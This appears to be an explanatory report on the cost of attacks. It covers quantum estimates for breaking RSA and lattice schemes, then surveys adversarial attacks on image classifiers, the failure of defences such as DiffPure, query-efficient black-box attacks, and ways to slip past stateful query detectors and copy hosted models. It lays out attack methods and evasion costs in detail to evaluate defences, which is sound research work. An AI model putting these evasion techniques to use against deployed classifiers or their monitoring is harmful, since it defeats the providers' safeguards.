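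Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million physical qubits to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer in 8 hours. Gidney (2025) reduced the estimate to under one million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. He kept the same assumptions about the hardware's layout, speed and error rate, so the reduction came from better algorithms and error correction.

Part of the reduction came from using fewer qubits for longer. The 2019 design used 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits running for a full week would use 168 million. But a defender who wants to know when a sufficiently large machine will exist cares more about the number of qubits, which fell by a factor of 20.

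Before 2024, nobody knew how to factor an n-bit number with fewer than 1.5n logical qubits. Gidney recalls that n was widely assumed to be the minimum, because arithmetic on an n-bit number seemed to require n qubits to hold it. Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher then found a method that needs little more than 0.5n. It does the arithmetic separately on remainders modulo many small primes and keeps only an approximation of the combined result. For a 2,048-bit key, their method initially took 2 trillion of the most resource-intensive operations, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney reduced that number more than a hundredfold, which made the method practical for his design.

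The estimates have continued to fall. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) traces them from about a billion physical qubits in 2010 to a million in 2025, and suggests that newer error-correcting codes could bring them to 100,000 or fewer. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) proposes a design of that size. These codes need different hardware, and decoding them adds substantially to the running time, so the newest figures aren't directly comparable with Gidney's. Still, the estimated machine size has fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 without anyone attacking a real key.

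### The lattice results of November 2026

Most of the systems that NIST has chosen to replace RSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break such a system, an attacker has to solve a problem such as finding an unusually short line between two points of the grid. NIST's two main lattice standards are ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry that makes the keys much smaller than the large keys unstructured lattices need.

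In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers and its Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK, a structured signature scheme that NIST was still evaluating. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work to break the smallest version fell from 2^64 to 2^38, and the estimate for the next size up fell from 2^150 to 2^108 basic operations, which is still impractical. The attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general.

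On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm with much wider theoretical scope. The size of a structured lattice depends on the degree n of each structured component and the number of components, called the rank. For a fixed rank, the new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log n). If this running time is written as a power of 2, the exponent grows like (log₂ n)², ignoring constants. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises (log₂ n)² from 64 to 81, an increase of about a quarter. Cryptographers had expected the exponent to grow roughly in proportion to n, so that doubling n would roughly double it.

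This formula leaves out the constants, so it doesn't show how much computation breaking an actual key would take. If the running time is n^(c log₂ n) for some constant c, then at n = 256 it is 2^64 if c is 1, but 2^1,024 if c is 16. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, tried to settle the question in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Older attacks need vastly less computation, but they are still far from practical. By comparison, breaking RSA-2048 with the 2019 quantum design would take about 2^32 of its most resource-intensive operations.

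The standards are also protected because the running time rises steeply with the rank, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by increasing the rank while n stays at 256. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, written just before the paper became public, concluded that the main structured-lattice problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes him as adding, after he read the paper, that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the extra running time that higher ranks require.

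FN-DSA, another NIST signature scheme, also uses structured lattices. Its larger version doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024, and the new algorithm gains the most from increases in degree. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, finds no practical attack on any of the three schemes but says that cryptographers should reassess the strength of the schemes' keys.

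Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. The algorithm does not affect AES, but it undermines the assumption that structured lattices are as hard as unstructured ones of similar size, which had justified the smaller keys. Aaronson had asked years earlier why NIST would not accept larger keys in exchange for a problem with less structure to exploit.

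CIRG expects further improvements soon, but does not know whether they will lower the cost of breaking the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up their transition. It also said that it and other cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), these projections concern how long the older, quantum-vulnerable systems will remain adequate, and NIST plans to retire those systems earlier than scheduled.

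### Unpublished weaknesses

The urgency had a cause unrelated to the lattice papers. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying that cryptography. These weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

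Neither statement names the affected systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's detailed guidance that they are probably 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic and which cryptographers have rated at 128 bits of security. He thinks RSA and larger curves might still serve as a stopgap. If he is right about the 256-bit curves, a cost estimate that had survived decades of public study was too high, but nobody outside the companies and the government can say by how many bits. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their deadline for replacing their own vulnerable cryptography from several years from now to the first half of 2027.

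## Why did image-classifier defences that stalled attacks fail?

Researchers have broken many defences for image classifiers with existing tools, whereas breaking a well-studied cipher or hash function usually takes new mathematics. Most of these defences stalled the standard attack but did not eliminate the adversarial examples, so they worked only until somebody repaired the attack.

### How the attack works

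A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each possible label and chooses the label with the highest one. To measure how close it is to a mistake, an attacker uses the loss L(x′, y), which is small when the classifier is confident in the correct label y and grows as it comes to favour another. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise it:

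maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The condition is the per-pixel limit from the threat model. For small test images, this is commonly ε = 8/255, or 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attacker moves each value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss, and Proj then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. If ε is 8 levels and α is 2, a value that starts at 100 might rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108, but it can't go higher.

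An attack changes each pixel value only slightly, but a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the effects of these changes on the loss add up. One gradient gives the direction in which to change every value. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that a single gradient evaluation can be enough to fool an image classifier, while attacks on language models need thousands.

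PGD fails if the gradient is uninformative. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give the example of a defender who rounds the logits to extremely fine steps. The rounding hardly ever changes a label, so almost every adversarial example still works. But the rounded score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Researchers call this gradient masking. The attacker can get around it by comparing the scores at two points far enough apart to fall on different steps, or by deleting the rounding from a private copy of the model.

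### Defensive distillation

In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains one network to imitate the output probabilities of another. During training, they divided the logits by a large constant before converting them to probabilities. They left out this division once the network was in use, which made its logits unusually far apart.

The conversion makes each label's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. If the correct label's logit is 200 higher than another's, the other label gets a probability of about e^−200, or 10^−87. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient of the usual loss also becomes zero.

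That same year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner restored the attacks by again dividing the logits by a large constant. With a constant of 100, the gap of 200 shrinks to 2, the other label's probability rises to about 12%, and the gradient becomes usable. The division adds almost no computation to the attack, and it doesn't change which logit is highest, so an image that fools the adjusted copy also fools the original.

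Carlini and Wagner also introduced a loss that compares the logits directly, so its gradient does not vanish even when the network is extremely confident. Their attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. It maximises L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖, where λ sets the penalty for changing the image, and finds a suitable λ by binary search.

### The defences of 2018

Anish Athalye then joined Carlini and Wagner to examine nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed white-box robustness. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits the designers had set.

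Two of these defences relied on the assumption that stronger attacks would take too much computation. One randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The paper introducing it tested attacks on a small set of these random patterns and called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". The other, PixelDefend, used a generative model to rewrite each image as a more probable one. Attacking it directly seemed to require gradients through the whole rewriting process. The PixelDefend paper ruled this out because of the computation involved and because gradients tend to vanish over so many steps.

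The attack on random resizing only needed to sample the possible patterns. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient for a few random patterns and changes the image in the average direction, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). It reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% in the designers' tests to zero.

A different shortcut defeated PixelDefend. The defence's rewritten image closely resembles the original, so the attacker runs the generative model as usual but computes the gradient as if the model had returned the image unchanged. This avoids differentiating through the generative model, which was the computationally demanding step. The shortcut is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a component that is hard to differentiate with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients. BPDA also defeated thermometer encoding,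 a defence that turns a pixel value such as 0.66 into a row of digits, 1111110000. The digits change in sudden jumps, so the attacker computes gradients from a smooth ramp instead.

Averaging ten gradients was enough to defeat another of the random defences. Each step of the attack then takes ten times as much computation, which adds just over three bits of security on the scale used for ciphers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The extra computation could deter only an attacker who was already close to losing money on the attack.

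### Thirteen more defences

In 2018 about a third of new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 recent ones and weakened or defeated them all without any fundamentally new technique. The table shows classifiers' accuracy under attack in some cases from both studies. All use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images with ten labels, except random resizing, which uses the larger photographs of ImageNet.

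| Defence | Study | Main repair to the attack | Designers' figure | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | Smooth stand-in | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing | 2018 | Averaging over random patterns | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | Smooth stand-in | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners Take All | 2020 | Averaging over nearby images | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | Better loss function | 57% | Under 5% |
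| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | More and larger steps | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 2020 | Averaging over random mixtures | About 57% | 43.9% |

The last row looks less dramatic, but the same classifier had an accuracy of 42.5% without the defence.

The ensemble diversity defence trains several networks to disagree about wrong labels. Its designers tested it with only 10 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%, and running the attack three times cut it to 7%. They finished with another existing attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original. The three 250-step PGD runs took 75 times as much computation as the designers' test, which is about six bits of extra work.

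k-Winners Take All was much more expensive to attack. Its designers deliberately made the network's scores jump at the slightest change to the image. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradients at 20,000 nearby points for each of 100 steps, which comes to 2 million gradients per image. That is 20,000 times as many as an ordinary 100-step attack needs, or about 14 bits. But the network is small, and a processor that computed 5,000 gradients a second would need less than seven minutes.

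Breaking other defences required a better loss function. One detector compared an image's logits before and after adding random noise, because adversarial examples usually react to noise differently from ordinary images. Images made with PGD had unusually high confidence, and those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack were unusually fragile. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image x_t with a different label from the input x, then altered x into an image x′ with matching logits z by minimising ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖². With those logits, x′ looked normal to the detector. The designers had reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. Matching the logits reduced this to 17% or less, and averaging over the noise reduced it to zero.

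Gradient masking leaves signs, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five. One is that attacks keep failing even when they may change the image without limit. In its designers' own tests, the defence based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy when pixel values could change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn every image the same grey, and with ten equally common labels no classifier can then be right more than 10% of the time. Researchers later began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the signs miss some cases of masking, so passing the checklist does not prove a defence sound.

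Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly, resisted attacks better. The 2018 study could not disprove the claims for one such model, which kept 47% accuracy under attack. Adding a defence that masks gradients often made adversarially trained models less robust. With thermometer encoding, accuracy fell to 30%. This is probably because the defence also stalls the attack used in training, so the classifier never sees the hardest examples.

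These attacks mainly required skilled labour. Tramèr and colleagues had to study each defence and design an attack for it, which AI agents have since begun to do. AutoAttack, an automated suite of standard attacks, had been tried on four of the 13 defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded, while the attacks Tramèr and colleagues designed succeeded completely.

### An attack that designers called infeasible

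Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, proposed a detector that attacks every incoming image and counts the steps it takes to change the label. Most adversarial examples lie just across the boundary between two labels, so a second attack changes their label quickly. In one test on CIFAR-10, changing the label took an average of 14 queries for adversarial examples and 65 for ordinary images. The threshold for rejection was 35.

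An attacker who knows about the detector could search for an image that minimises

J(x) + β · max(k − s(x), 0),

where J is low when the image fools the classifier, s(x) is the number of steps the detector would count, k is the number needed to pass, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues call this attack "infeasible if not impossible". They say that s(x) has no usable gradient, and that an attacker working without gradients would have to run the detector's attack inside every step of their own. They therefore left it untested. Instead they tried adversarial examples that lie further past the boundary, and when they combined the detector with a second defence, no more than 3% of these succeeded.

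Their argument about computation is weak, because the detector itself runs the inner attack on every image it checks. An attacker who stopped each inner attack after 35 steps could test 1,000 candidates in 35,000 steps. Tramèr and colleagues had computed more than 50 times that many gradients to attack a single image protected by k-Winners Take All.

Tramèr and colleagues had already beaten a related detector, which rejected images that took too many steps to attack or reacted too strongly to noise. Testing 1,000 candidate alterations of each image took several minutes, but a binary search was faster and more reliable. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

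So an attack with another attack inside it can take a practical amount of computation, but it wouldn't necessarily defeat Zhao and colleagues' detector, which rejects images that take too few steps to attack. To pass, an attacker has to push the image further past the boundary, and their experiments suggest that this requires more visible changes. Those experiments are better evidence for the detector than the argument about how much computation an attack needs.

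### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the clearest case of a defence that seemed safe because attacking it took a lot of computation. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. The defence adds enough noise to an incoming image to drown out an attacker's small changes, but not so much that the subject of the picture disappears. The model then removes the noise over many steps before the image reaches the classifier.

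Attacking the whole defence with PGD requires a gradient through every denoising step. Software normally computes this gradient by working backwards through the calculation, using intermediate results saved on the way forward, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five steps on a 256 × 256 image can take up to 25 gigabytes. At that rate, 100 steps would take about 500 gigabytes.

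Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate results by solving a second equation backwards instead of saving them. Under this attack, one classifier protected by DiffPure still classified 70.64% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They reported gains over adversarial training of up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 on ImageNet.

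The result could mean that DiffPure removes the attacker's changes, or that the reconstructed gradients are too inaccurate to find changes that survive it. The shortcut that defeated PixelDefend computes gradients as if the defence returned the image unchanged. It could not show which explanation was correct, because DiffPure's accuracy stays at 86% against it.

Stronger attacks appeared in 2023. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) computed gradients through a version of the denoising process short enough to fit in memory. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) divided the process into segments, handled them one at a time, and reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 20 points.

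Researchers also turned to gradient checkpointing, which gives exact gradients. The attacker saves only the partly denoised image after each step, then works backwards to compute the gradient, reloading each image and recomputing the rest of that step. A saved CIFAR-10 image takes about 12 kilobytes, so 100 of them fit in little more than a megabyte. The attack takes longer because every step has to run twice. As Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM*, the technique dates from 2016, so the memory problem had a published solution six years before DiffPure appeared.

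In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) combined checkpointing with averaging over 20 random runs per step. They also retested the earlier attacks on DiffPure with CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy left in the retest | Minutes per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjoint method (2022) | 91.67% | 23 |
| Shortened process (2023) | 50.59% | 4 |
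| DiffAttack (2023) | 61.57% | Not given |
| Exact gradients (2026) | 42–43% | 18 |

The adjoint method was the slowest of the three timed attacks and hardly worked. DiffAttack's original figure was 46.88%, compared with 61.57% in the retest. DiffPure's noise is random, so the same image can get the right label on one run and the wrong label on the next. If a tester stops at the first wrong label, some successes are luck. Du and colleagues instead averaged the classifier's scores over 50 runs for each image. Their measure suits an attacker who has only one try, but an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one run to produce the wrong label.

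Du and colleagues needed only graphics cards with 12 gigabytes of memory, but a full experiment on 510 images took nine days. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a similar defence took two days on two A100s, a type of data-centre processor. Each A100 processed 16 images a day, and the paper concludes that scaling up would be difficult. That is true for a researcher who has to test hundreds of images, but an attacker may need only one, which takes 90 minutes and would cost $3 if an A100 rents for $2 an hour. The computing time therefore hindered thorough testing of DiffPure more than it hindered attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues also left one version of a defence untested because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time.

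An older purification defence, based on a different kind of generative model, owed even more of its apparent robustness to weak tests. It takes 1,500 steps to clean an image, and ordinary gradient computation ran out of memory after 150. A smoothed version of the defence kept 49.80% accuracy against attacks that used approximate gradients, but only 6.08% against attacks that used exact ones. Hill, who helped design the original defence, was one of the three researchers who broke it.

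DiffPure has kept more of its robustness. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now 42–43%, about 28 points below the original figure, and that loss is five times its reported lead over adversarial training. On 100 ImageNet photographs, attacks using exact gradients reduced two classifiers' accuracy to 22% and 34%, compared with 41% and 44% in the original tests.

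## Can query limits make attacks on hosted models too expensive?

A company that hosts its own classifier doesn't reveal the gradients that PGD needs, so an attacker has to send queries, either to estimate the gradients or to run an attack that doesn't use them. The provider can charge for queries, limit them and look for suspicious patterns in them. These measures give less protection when an attack needs fewer queries, and the number needed has fallen sharply since 2017.

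### Finding a direction without the gradient

If the model returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by adjusting one pixel value at a time slightly and measuring how the scores change. *ZOO* (2017) attacked classifiers this way. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so testing each one in both directions takes about 300,000 queries for a single gradient. *ZOO* used several shortcuts to avoid testing them all.

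Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once. Their attack adds n random noise patterns uᵢ to the image, records the score F of the label the attacker wants, and computes

gradient ≈ (1/σn) Σ F(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ,

where σ sets the strength of the noise. Patterns that raise the score get more weight than patterns that lower it, so the average points roughly towards a higher score. With this estimate in place of the true gradient, PGD works as before. Ilyas and colleagues forced a classifier of ImageNet photographs to give a randomly chosen wrong label, using a median of 11,550 queries per image.

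When the model returned only its top label, the median rose to 2.7 million queries. The attacker had no score to compare, so Ilyas and colleagues made one by adding noise to each image many times and counting how often the wanted label appeared. They cite a commercial service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, hiding the scores would raise the cost of attacking one image from about $28 to about $6,500, a factor of about 230, or nearly eight bits.

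Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had already found another way to attack a model using only its labels. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and makes it look more like the original. At each step the attacker moves the image in a random sideways direction, then slightly towards the original, and keeps the change only if the label is still wrong, so the image follows the boundary between right and wrong labels. Finding the smallest change took about 1.2 million queries, though finding a barely visible one took far fewer. The attack also defeated defensive distillation, because it doesn't use the gradients that distillation masks.

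The Boundary Attack learns little from the steps it rejects. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses them too. From a point x on the boundary, the attacker tries B small random steps δu_b and computes

direction ≈ (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b,

where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Steps that lead to a wrong label pull the average towards them, and steps that lead back to the right label push it away. The attacker moves in the resulting direction, returns to the boundary by binary search and repeats the process, starting with 100 random steps per round. On small images, HopSkipJump achieved with 1,000 queries a success rate that the Boundary Attack reached only after 20,000.

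*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs the model's scores but does not estimate a gradient. It changes the colour of randomly placed squares and keeps each change that makes the model less confident in the correct label. Half of its successful attacks on one ImageNet classifier took 11 queries or fewer.

Newer label-only attacks come close to this. RayS and its successor ADBA raise or lower every pixel value by the same amount, and search for the best combination by reversing the direction of change for a whole block of values at a time. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the starting point by building the first pattern of changes from the image's mixture of coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries. The attack then reverses blocks that follow this pattern. The table compares attacks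 on ImageNet classifiers when each pixel value may change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Median queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilyas and colleagues (2018) | Label | A chosen wrong label | 2,700,000 |
| Ilyas and colleagues (2018) | Scores | A chosen wrong label | 11,550 |
| Square Attack (2019) | Scores | Any wrong label | 11 |
| RayS | Label | Any wrong label | 263 |
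| ADBA | Label | Any wrong label | 102 |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Label | Any wrong label | 39 |

Much of the difference between the first row and the last comes from the easier goal. In the last three rows, which come from one test on the same classifier, the median fell by a factor of seven, or less than three bits. Attacks have continued to improve, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports one that needs fewer queries than 13 earlier methods.

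Limiting the rate of queries now barely hinders an attacker who will accept any wrong label. Google's image service once allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours, while 39 take just over a second. One version of Liu and colleagues' attack fooled four commercial services on 75% to 100% of test images, with an average of about 20 queries per success, which would cost about 3 cents at $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

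### Queries that attract attention

Counting every query equally can understate the attacker's cost. An attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter has to submit many versions that the filter flags, and the provider may suspend the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, found that existing label-only attacks make large numbers of these flagged queries. In HopSkipJump, for example, about half of the random steps from the decision boundary land on the forbidden side.

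Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, although some need many more queries overall. Suppose an attack makes 2,000 queries at $1.50 per 1,000, and 1,000 of them are flagged, each costing the attacker a $1 account. The attack would cost $1,003 in total. One with twice as many queries but 7.3 times fewer flagged ones would cost about $143. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) minimises this kind of total directly and reports savings of up to 40% over earlier methods in some settings.

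*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even these stealthier attacks make a few hundred flagged queries, which is plenty to alert a defender. The objection is fair where the provider has staff or software watching for such queries. It applies less to a service that labels pictures, because no label is forbidden and a wrong answer looks like any other.

### A detector with a memory

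A provider can also try to detect the attack. To estimate a direction, an attacker has to send many nearly identical images, which honest customers seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that stores each account's recent queries and compares every new one with them.

The detector compares pictures using a similarity encoder, a neural network that turns each picture into 256 numbers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained it to give similar numbers to two versions of one picture and different numbers to unrelated pictures. Comparing pixels directly would be easy to evade, because a slight shift or rotation changes most of a picture's pixel values. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar stored queries and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the provider cancels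 the account.

They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order. At that rate, an honest customer would lose an account after 1,000 queries on average. They acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate.

The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 against attackers who wanted a specific wrong label and could see only the model's output labels. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. Ilyas and colleagues' attack took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Each attack triggered about one detection per 51 queries, which is the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 stored queries for comparison.

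An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise the queries, a technique that Chen, Carlini and Wagner call query blinding. Changing the brightness or contrast of each picture helped little. Their best method trained another neural network to produce versions of a picture that look different from one another but keep the same label. With this method, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. Against a simpler detector that compared pixels, it triggered 12.

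They then estimated what it would cost to avoid detection altogether. Suppose the provider stores the last 10,000 queries from each account. An attacker who somehow knows when the next detection is coming can send 10,000 unrelated pictures first, which pushes the incriminating ones out of storage. The cost is

detections × buffer size × price per query = 97 × 10,000 × $0.0015 = $1,455,

which they round to $1,500. Without the detector, their best attack would cost about $20. The detector therefore adds about six bits, and storing the encoded queries costs the provider less than a tenth of a cent per customer per month.

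Of the three factors, the provider controls the buffer size and the price, but the number of detections depends on the best known attack. An attack that triggered only 5 detections, for example, would cost 5 × 10,000 × $0.0015 = $75. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also considered storing queries for 100 hours instead of keeping a fixed number. If an attacker waited for the stored queries to expire after each detection, an attack with 97 detections would take more than a year, but one with 5 would take only three weeks.

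The attacker can also accept the bans and open new accounts. Emptying the buffer costs $15 per detection, so opening a new account is cheaper whenever it costs less than that. At $1 each, 97 accounts cost $97. Enlarging the buffer a hundredfold raises the total cost of emptying it to $145,500 but doesn't change the cost of the accounts, so in practice each detection costs the attacker no more than the price of a new account.

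### How the detectors fared

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, attacked the 2019 detector with standard attacks spread over several accounts. They first got one account banned and sent the same picture from another, to check whether the provider compared queries across accounts. HopSkipJump then succeeded every time with 1,063 queries and 21 accounts, even though it used only the model's predicted labels and had to produce a specific label chosen in advance. Square Attack, which used the model's scores and could produce any wrong label, needed only two accounts.

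Even without disguising its queries, HopSkipJump triggered only about 20 detections instead of 97, because it needed so few queries. With 20 detections, the formula's estimate falls from $1,455 to $300. The comparison is rough, since the two teams measured changes to the image differently. But HopSkipJump appeared in the same year as the detector, so the better attack was available almost from the start. An attack that finishes in 39 queries would avoid detection, because the detector needs 51.

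Later detectors compared queries across all accounts, so opening new accounts no longer helped. One such detector, Blacklight, reduces each image to a set of short fingerprints and refuses to answer any query that shares too many with an earlier one. Its designers reported that no attack they tried succeeded, and estimated that an attacker who waited for each daily reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack.

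Feng and colleagues used the detector's refusals to choose how much noise their attack needs. The attack tries one noise level and counts how many queries the detector refuses. If the detector refuses too many, the attack tries stronger noise; otherwise it tries weaker noise. This binary search finds the weakest noise that the detector will usually accept. The attack then runs as normal with that noise and replaces any query that the detector still refuses.

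Chen, Carlini and Wagner considered whether bans might reveal how their secret encoder works. They calculated that an attacker could learn at most about 5.6 bits per account and would probably need thousands of accounts. Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker facing this kind of detector doesn't need the encoder, only a few settings such as the strength of the noise.

Their changes raised one attack's success rate against Blacklight from 0% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and to 100% on ImageNet. For every detector they tested, at least one attack succeeded 98% of the time or more. On CIFAR-10 the attack took about 1,540 queries, compared with 900 on an undefended model, so Blacklight added less than $1 to its cost. The largest extra cost was about $18, for HopSkipJump with a chosen label on ImageNet, and that attack succeeded against Blacklight only half the time.

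Making the detector stricter didn't stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch for a given rate of false alarms. False alarms would affect some customers more than others, because some send many similar images. A security camera, for example, sends almost the same picture all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives this example and describes a detector that instead looks for runs of queries where the model's two highest scores are nearly equal. Such queries lie close to the boundary,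 even if the pictures differ.

The 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues also got past Blacklight. Adding random noise to each query kept the fingerprints from matching, and the attack fooled the classifier on 41% to 43% of images within 100 queries without being detected once. Without the noise, Blacklight detected it more than three-quarters of the time. Blacklight still stops attackers who haven't adapted, since its detection rate against the older label-only attacks in the same test was 95% to 100%.

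None of these detectors can catch an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model and sends it once. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggested adding a form of adversarial training that uses examples from several other models. In their tests, this cut the success rate of one such attack from 59% to 16%, but it raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Copying the model

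The best substitute is a copy of the target. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records its answers and uses them to train or reconstruct a copy. The attacker pays for these queries once and can then search for adversarial examples on the copy without limit, so a marginal cost becomes a fixed one. The copy may also be valuable in itself, since it can compete with the original.

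Similarity detectors are poorly suited to stopping model extraction, because someone copying a model wants varied inputs. An earlier detector, PRADA, looked for extraction by checking whether the distances between a customer's queries followed the usual bell curve. Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker can restore the curve with dummy queries, so the attacker has to pay for some extra queries but can still copy the model.

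In 2022 Adam Dziedzic and colleagues proposed calibrated proof of work instead. As in proof-of-work schemes for e-mail, the customer's computer must solve a puzzle, in this case before it can read the model's answer. The puzzles get harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model's training data, so queries typical of extraction require more computation than ordinary ones. The provider estimates how much the queries reveal with methods from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of information leakage. In their experiments, the puzzles increased the computation attackers needed by a factor of up to 100, and at most about doubled it for ordinary customers.

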